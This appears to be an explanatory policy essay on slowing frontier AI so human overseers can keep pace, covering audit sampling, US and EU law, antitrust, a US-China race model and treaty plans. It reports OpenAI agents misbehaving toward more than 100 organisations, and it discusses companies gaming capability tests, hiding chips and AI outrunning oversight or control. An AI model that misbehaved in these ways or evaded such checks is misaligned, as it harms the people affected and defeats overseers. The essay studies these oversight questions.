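If a company mislabels a tenth of its work, auditors have a 96 percent chance of catching it in any one report. If it mislabels a fiftieth, the chance is only 45 percent for one report, but 97 percent over six reports, or about three months. These figures assume that auditors recognise every false label they see. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching the company that mislabelled a tenth would fall to 79 percent for each report.

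Companies also need a reason to report honestly. Larsen and Dean would first add the disclosures to the safety frameworks that developers publish under California law, then move them to financial reports or to a regulation with serious penalties. Chief executives and boards would probably check the figures much more carefully if false ones could bring legal liability.

### Comparing the limits

| Limit | What it restricts | What auditors have to check | How it could depend on overseers |
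|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | Computing power for experiments and training | How the company labels its work, and whether it has hidden computers | The cap rises when overseers pass a test |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build later ones | Which model each research job uses | The wait ends when overseers pass |
| Capability limit | How capable the next model may be | The model's test results, and whether there are secret training runs | A pass unlocks the next level |

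A cap is probably the best place to start because auditors can enforce it without judging how dangerous a model is. But under a fixed cap, a company would still eventually reach the next level of capability, whether or not its overseers were ready.

A capability limit is closest to the conditional rule, but it is harder to enforce. Companies can game the tests or loss figures it depends on, and auditors may learn that a model is over the limit only after the company has trained it. During a waiting period, the model already exists, and auditors have to make sure that nobody uses it for research.

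A government could cap research while it developed a test for overseers, then add a capability limit once the test worked. The research cap would still be useful after that. Lifland warns that delaying training alone would let unused improvements build up, and the cap would slow that build-up.

### American law

State laws so far mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law limits how fast AI may advance or requires testing the people who check it.

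US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying advanced AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they wouldn't directly slow an American developer.

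Amodei has also outlined a broader law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
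4. A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, a power that evaluators now lack. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. But the principles don't require companies to wait until overseers have passed a test. Congress could add that requirement to the fourth or fifth principle.

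Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports both positions but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety because companies' incentives differ from the public's.

Such a law is unlikely to pass. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing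 to cooperate on safety.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If Congress does nothing, companies might try to set a limit among themselves, but this could break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit what they sell. An agreement to hold back better models could closely resemble an agreement to limit sales.

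A good motive might not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

Governments have also acted against agreements to slow down technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases. AI companies would say that their agreement gave the public a safety benefit instead of withholding one, but after the 1978 decision they couldn't count on an American court to accept that argument.

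Companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it postponed training, and they can jointly ask for legislation. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Congress could write an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. A legal limit is the simplest answer, because each company then obeys the government and needs no deal with its rivals. An agreement to admit evaluators, like the White House accord, is much less risky than one to delay products.

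### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating overseers. It covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the act's term for over-reliance on a system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before anyone acts on certain remote biometric identifications, such as a face match, at least two qualified people must usually confirm the result separately.

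But the act doesn't set how many errors an overseer has to catch. An employer could hold a training course and record who attended without testing whether attendees could spot a wrong recommendation. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

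Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and can order a model off the European market. These powers mostly concern models offered in Europe, so a model that an American company used only for its own research could fall outside them. The act therefore gives Europe some control over which models are sold there, but little over how fast companies develop new ones.

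### Who would do the enforcing?

Auditors and regulators are overseers too, and they need enough skilled people. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord build frontier models. If each published a report every two weeks with 30 sampled projects, auditors would have this many to examine each year:

5 × 26 × 30 = 3,900

At two working days per project, that is a year's work for about 35 people. They would have to understand current AI research well enough to recognize a misleading description, and people with that skill can usually earn far more at the AI companies. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and does much else, had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists.

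METR, an outside evaluator, announced in August that it had received commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 140 specialists for a year, assuming each costs $500,000, including equipment. But inspectors need years of experience, which money can't quickly buy. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as does access, EconoTimes reports.

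Enforcers would also have to protect what they learned. Complete logs from every frontier company would be very valuable to a thief. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

An agency without enough experts may leave the checking to the companies it regulates. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would take a similar risk if it accepted a company's labels because nobody on its staff could challenge them.

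A regulator could test its auditors as it would test a company's overseers, by mixing projects it knows are falsely labeled into their samples and counting how many they catch. If they catch only half, it should train them or hire better ones before relying on their reports to relax a cap.

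## Would rivals slow down, and is the delay worth its cost?

An American law could hold back American companies while Chinese developers carried on, and opponents of pacing fear that China would then overtake the United States. Some supporters reply that the American lead is big enough to allow a delay, and others that the two countries could slow down together. Which reply works depends on how long the delay has to be, and supporters disagree widely about that.

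### A race between two countries

Suppose countries A and B can each develop AI slowly, which gives overseers time to catch up, or fast. These numbers show how much each country likes each outcome:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both countries like a shared slow pace best, but the worst outcome is to be the only one that slows. If A thinks B will go slowly with probability *p*, its average results are:

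slow: 4p

fast: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Going slowly is better for a country only if the probability that the other country also goes slowly is above two-thirds. Two countries that would both rather slow down could therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will slow down.

With verification, A loses less if it wrongly trusts B to go slowly. If A's inspectors notice early that B has sped up, A can speed up too. A then gets perhaps 1 instead of 0, and B gets 2 instead of 3. Going slowly now gives A an average of 1 + 3p, where p is the probability that B also goes slowly. Going fast gives A 2, so A needs to be only one-third sure that B will go slowly.

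Some leaders may prefer winning to a shared slow pace. If going fast alone were worth 5, each country would do better by going fast whatever the other did. Trust wouldn't change that, but inspection could. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, cheating on a slow partner is worth 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from a shared slow pace once *d* is above one-third.

Recursive self-improvement could make winning worth much more. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first laboratory to reach the acceleration could end up effectively many years ahead. Public opinion doesn't remove this pressure. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans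 thought AI was developing too fast, but argues that slowing down alone wouldn't work.

### How big is the American lead?

The US lead over China is short when measured by model quality. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A year earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

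The US lead in computing power is much larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack estimates it at about nine to one and argues that this is America's real advantage. Wang's estimate is about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the total and China 12 percent, or about six to one.

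Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for others, so at equal capability the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

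These figures suggest that the United States could adopt the 15 percent cap on capabilities research proposed by Larsen and Dean without losing much of its lead. By the earlier calculation, the cap would slow American research by a factor of 2.1, to about 90 percent of the Chinese speed. The United States would then lose a little over a month of its lead each year.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks.

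But if American laboratories really worked 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by almost 11 months in a year, and estimates of the lead have barely changed. These are rough estimates by different people, so they may have missed some growth. Chinese developers may also be keeping up by copying.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail:

- *China pools its computing power.* If China put half of its total into research, Parrack thinks each American frontier laboratory could still match that with a small fraction of its own.
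- *Export controls fail.* This is the more serious objection. If China tripled its computing power, the American laboratory's advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and it would work less than 10 percent faster.
- *The United States loses its lead by accident.* Parrack suggests spending perhaps twice as much computing power on research as China does, so that the lead keeps growing. That requires a good estimate of what China spends.

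### Does slowing the leader also slow the copiers?

A developer can copy a rival by stealing its model or research secrets, or by distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Parrack doubts that American laboratories can currently keep out a determined state, so they could lose a lead very quickly. Pacing would give the laboratories time to improve their security.

A slower leader also gives followers less to copy. If half of a Chinese laboratory's progress came from copying and the American pace halved, the laboratory's progress would fall by a quarter. If all of it came from copying, the laboratory would slow as much as the Americans. Nobody has measured well how much progress comes from copying. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model, the researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where such models get their abilities. *America First*, by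 mtslive, concludes that if this breakdown is roughly right, pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

Companies could also leave distillers with less material by delaying public releases, which mtslive notes needn't slow their internal research much.

### What China has said

China's official statements support human control of AI but reject limits that others impose. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed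 a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

These statements predate the pacing proposals of 2026, so they don't show whether Beijing would accept a shared speed limit. The two governments have since discussed the risks. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that AI was at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, and Amodei notes that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

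Amodei wants to combine such talks with export controls on chips. Anthropic has argued that safety talks are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its lead in computing power. Export controls may make China more willing to negotiate, but they are the kind of measure that the 2023 initiative opposes.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman explains why inspection alone can't settle this. Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The simple game leaves out this conflict because it gives both countries the same reward for going slowly. Ord is more hopeful that the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because he expects more capable systems to make the danger visible.

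### Two plans for an international agreement

Proposals for a global limit predate the 2026 debate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The two most detailed current plans are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*:

| | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
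|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | How capable any country's AI may be, under a ceiling that rises over time |
| How others check it | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, intelligence | Chip tracking, audited data centres, publication of all AI research |
| What ends it | A proven science of alignment, controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project | Great confidence that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040 |

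Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This is a strict limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could still use existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level of computation but only about a week to reach the monitored level, so small secret experiments would still be possible.

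The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Inspectors would have to watch the people who can do such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

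Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. The two countries could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join or broke the rules. If that failed, they could disrupt its AI development by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't ready for such an agreement, and describe smaller steps that could lead up to it.

Plan A allows much more progress. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

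1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate existing ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
2. They move the chips to data centres where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.
3. They raise the ceiling on capability together, and everyone can use the resulting AI.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. They keep it in secure data centres and use it to work on alignment.
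5. They let AI go further once they are very sure that it is aligned.

If a country hid 1.5 percent of its chips for a secret project, its research would move at about an eighth of the speed that all the chips would allow, assuming research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The AI Futures Project expects such an effort to need more than ten years to become a decisive threat.

Neither plan would have good inspection tools at the start. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technology for checking what chips are doing isn't ready. Alexander thinks the tools would take one or two years to prepare. A treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

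Both agreements end when AI is safe enough, so somebody has to judge whether it is. In Plan A, AI systems from different companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. If a billion AIs each triggered one alert a year, and a person could examine 50 a day, reviewing the alerts would take about 80,000 people. Without capable overseers, the signatories could comply fully and still not know when to lift the limits.

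### How long should the delay be?

The case against delay rests on the fear that a country that loses its lead could never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, on this risk. During the Cold War, the United States could catch up in missiles by building more of them. Brose argues that if AI builds better AI, it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up" after falling behind.

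That is a good reason not to let a rival get far ahead, but it doesn't show that the winner would control the AI it built. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks why an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances would still obey the United States. If overseers don't improve, that question becomes harder to answer with every new model. Racing would then make sense only if AI overseers could take over the checking, or if falling behind were worse than losing control.

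Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for research on today's models, and the United States might keep its lead despite a delay that short. He believes developers can reduce the risk of disaster by training and testing models carefully, so the risk isn't fixed. A year or two would be enough if the main obstacle is work researchers already know how to do.

The delay would do much less for oversight. If oversight capacity grows 80 percent a year, as assumed earlier, it would rise 3.2-fold in two years. At the current pace, AI's time horizon grows that much in six months. If capacity didn't grow at all, Amodei's delay would help only by making models easier to oversee, for instance through better training that made them more honest.

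The AI Futures Project wants a delay of many years. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is far shorter than the time researchers need, so they can get that time only through an agreement with China. Lifland prefers an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

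Slow growth in human capacity strengthens the argument for many years. The table shows how long AI would have to stand still for overseers to absorb further progress at the 2026 rate, if demand for oversight rises with the time horizon:

| Yearly growth in oversight capacity | Wait to absorb one year of AI progress | Wait to absorb two years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 years | 8 years |
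| 50% | 6 years | 11 years |
| 20% | 13 years | 25 years |
| None | No wait is long enough | No wait is long enough |

With 20 percent growth in overseers' capacity, even Plan A's decade would not be long enough for them to catch up with one year of AI progress at the assumed rate. A halt of several decades would also leave time for slower forms of cognitive enhancement. If capacity didn't grow, the signatories would need a way to make AI safe that didn't depend on better overseers.

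Häggström wants a complete stop. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 doesn't help much if the driver can't see the edge. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the limit has to come well before that point.

The argument for stopping rather than slowing is strongest if overseers aren't improving, because a slower pace would then only delay the disaster. If they are improving, a slower pace might let them recognize the danger in time. But a stop has no natural end if their capacity never grows, and a unilateral stop may not last. Häggström wants companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, and to warn the public. Alexander has argued against this, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Scher and colleagues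 estimate that even a pause by every American company might gain only six months unless it persuaded China to join.

### What a delay would cost

If AI progress slows, people will die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The economy could still grow quickly, though. Under Plan A, discussed in the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would roughly double every year during the slowdown.

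Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay is costly. The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive today. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since without it everyone now alive will eventually die. Suppose a typical person has 40 years left, but would live 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Even a very dangerous attempt would then raise average life expectancy, as long as the chance of disaster, *p*, meets this condition:

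(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%

This calculation doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It also compares acting now with never acting, whereas the pacing debate is about when to act. Bostrom's fuller models add progress in safety, changes in quality of life and the declining value of extra years. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

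A simple version of the timing problem shows why overseers matter. About 0.75 percent of people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived, but has a 10 percent chance of killing them all. Waiting a year is better for people alive today if the new risk, *p′*, is low enough:

0.9925 × (1 − p′) > 0.90, so p′ < 9.3%

The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Better overseers or better alignment research might achieve that in a year. If neither improved, waiting would lead to deaths with no benefit.

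Counting future generations changes the answer, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a year's delay would not. Bostrom acknowledges in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves future generations out. People who will die soon without a cure also have more to gain from the gamble than young people do. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed and ignore the assumptions. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

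A delay could also concentrate power. The officials who set the limits would decide who may use the most capable AI, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would centralise chips and track researchers. They accept that a government could abuse this, but think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Plan A would publish research and let dozens of companies reach the frontier. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* would give the power to restrict dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. If the number of capable overseers didn't grow, a small group would make these decisions for as long as the limits lasted.

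When the limits lift, unused improvements could cause the sudden jump described earlier. If companies couldn't train larger models for five years but methods kept improving threefold a year, by the end the same computers could do the equivalent of 243 times as much training. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to avoid this, and Plan A would raise its ceiling gradually.

An agreement can also break down before it has served its purpose. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Hidden projects would advance during a delay, and cheaper computing would make them harder to find. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike while people waited for AI that might have helped prevent it. For these reasons, Alexander thinks a delay should last decades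 at most. If overseers needed longer than that, the countries would have to extend an agreement that was becoming harder to enforce, or go ahead without knowing whether the AI was safe.
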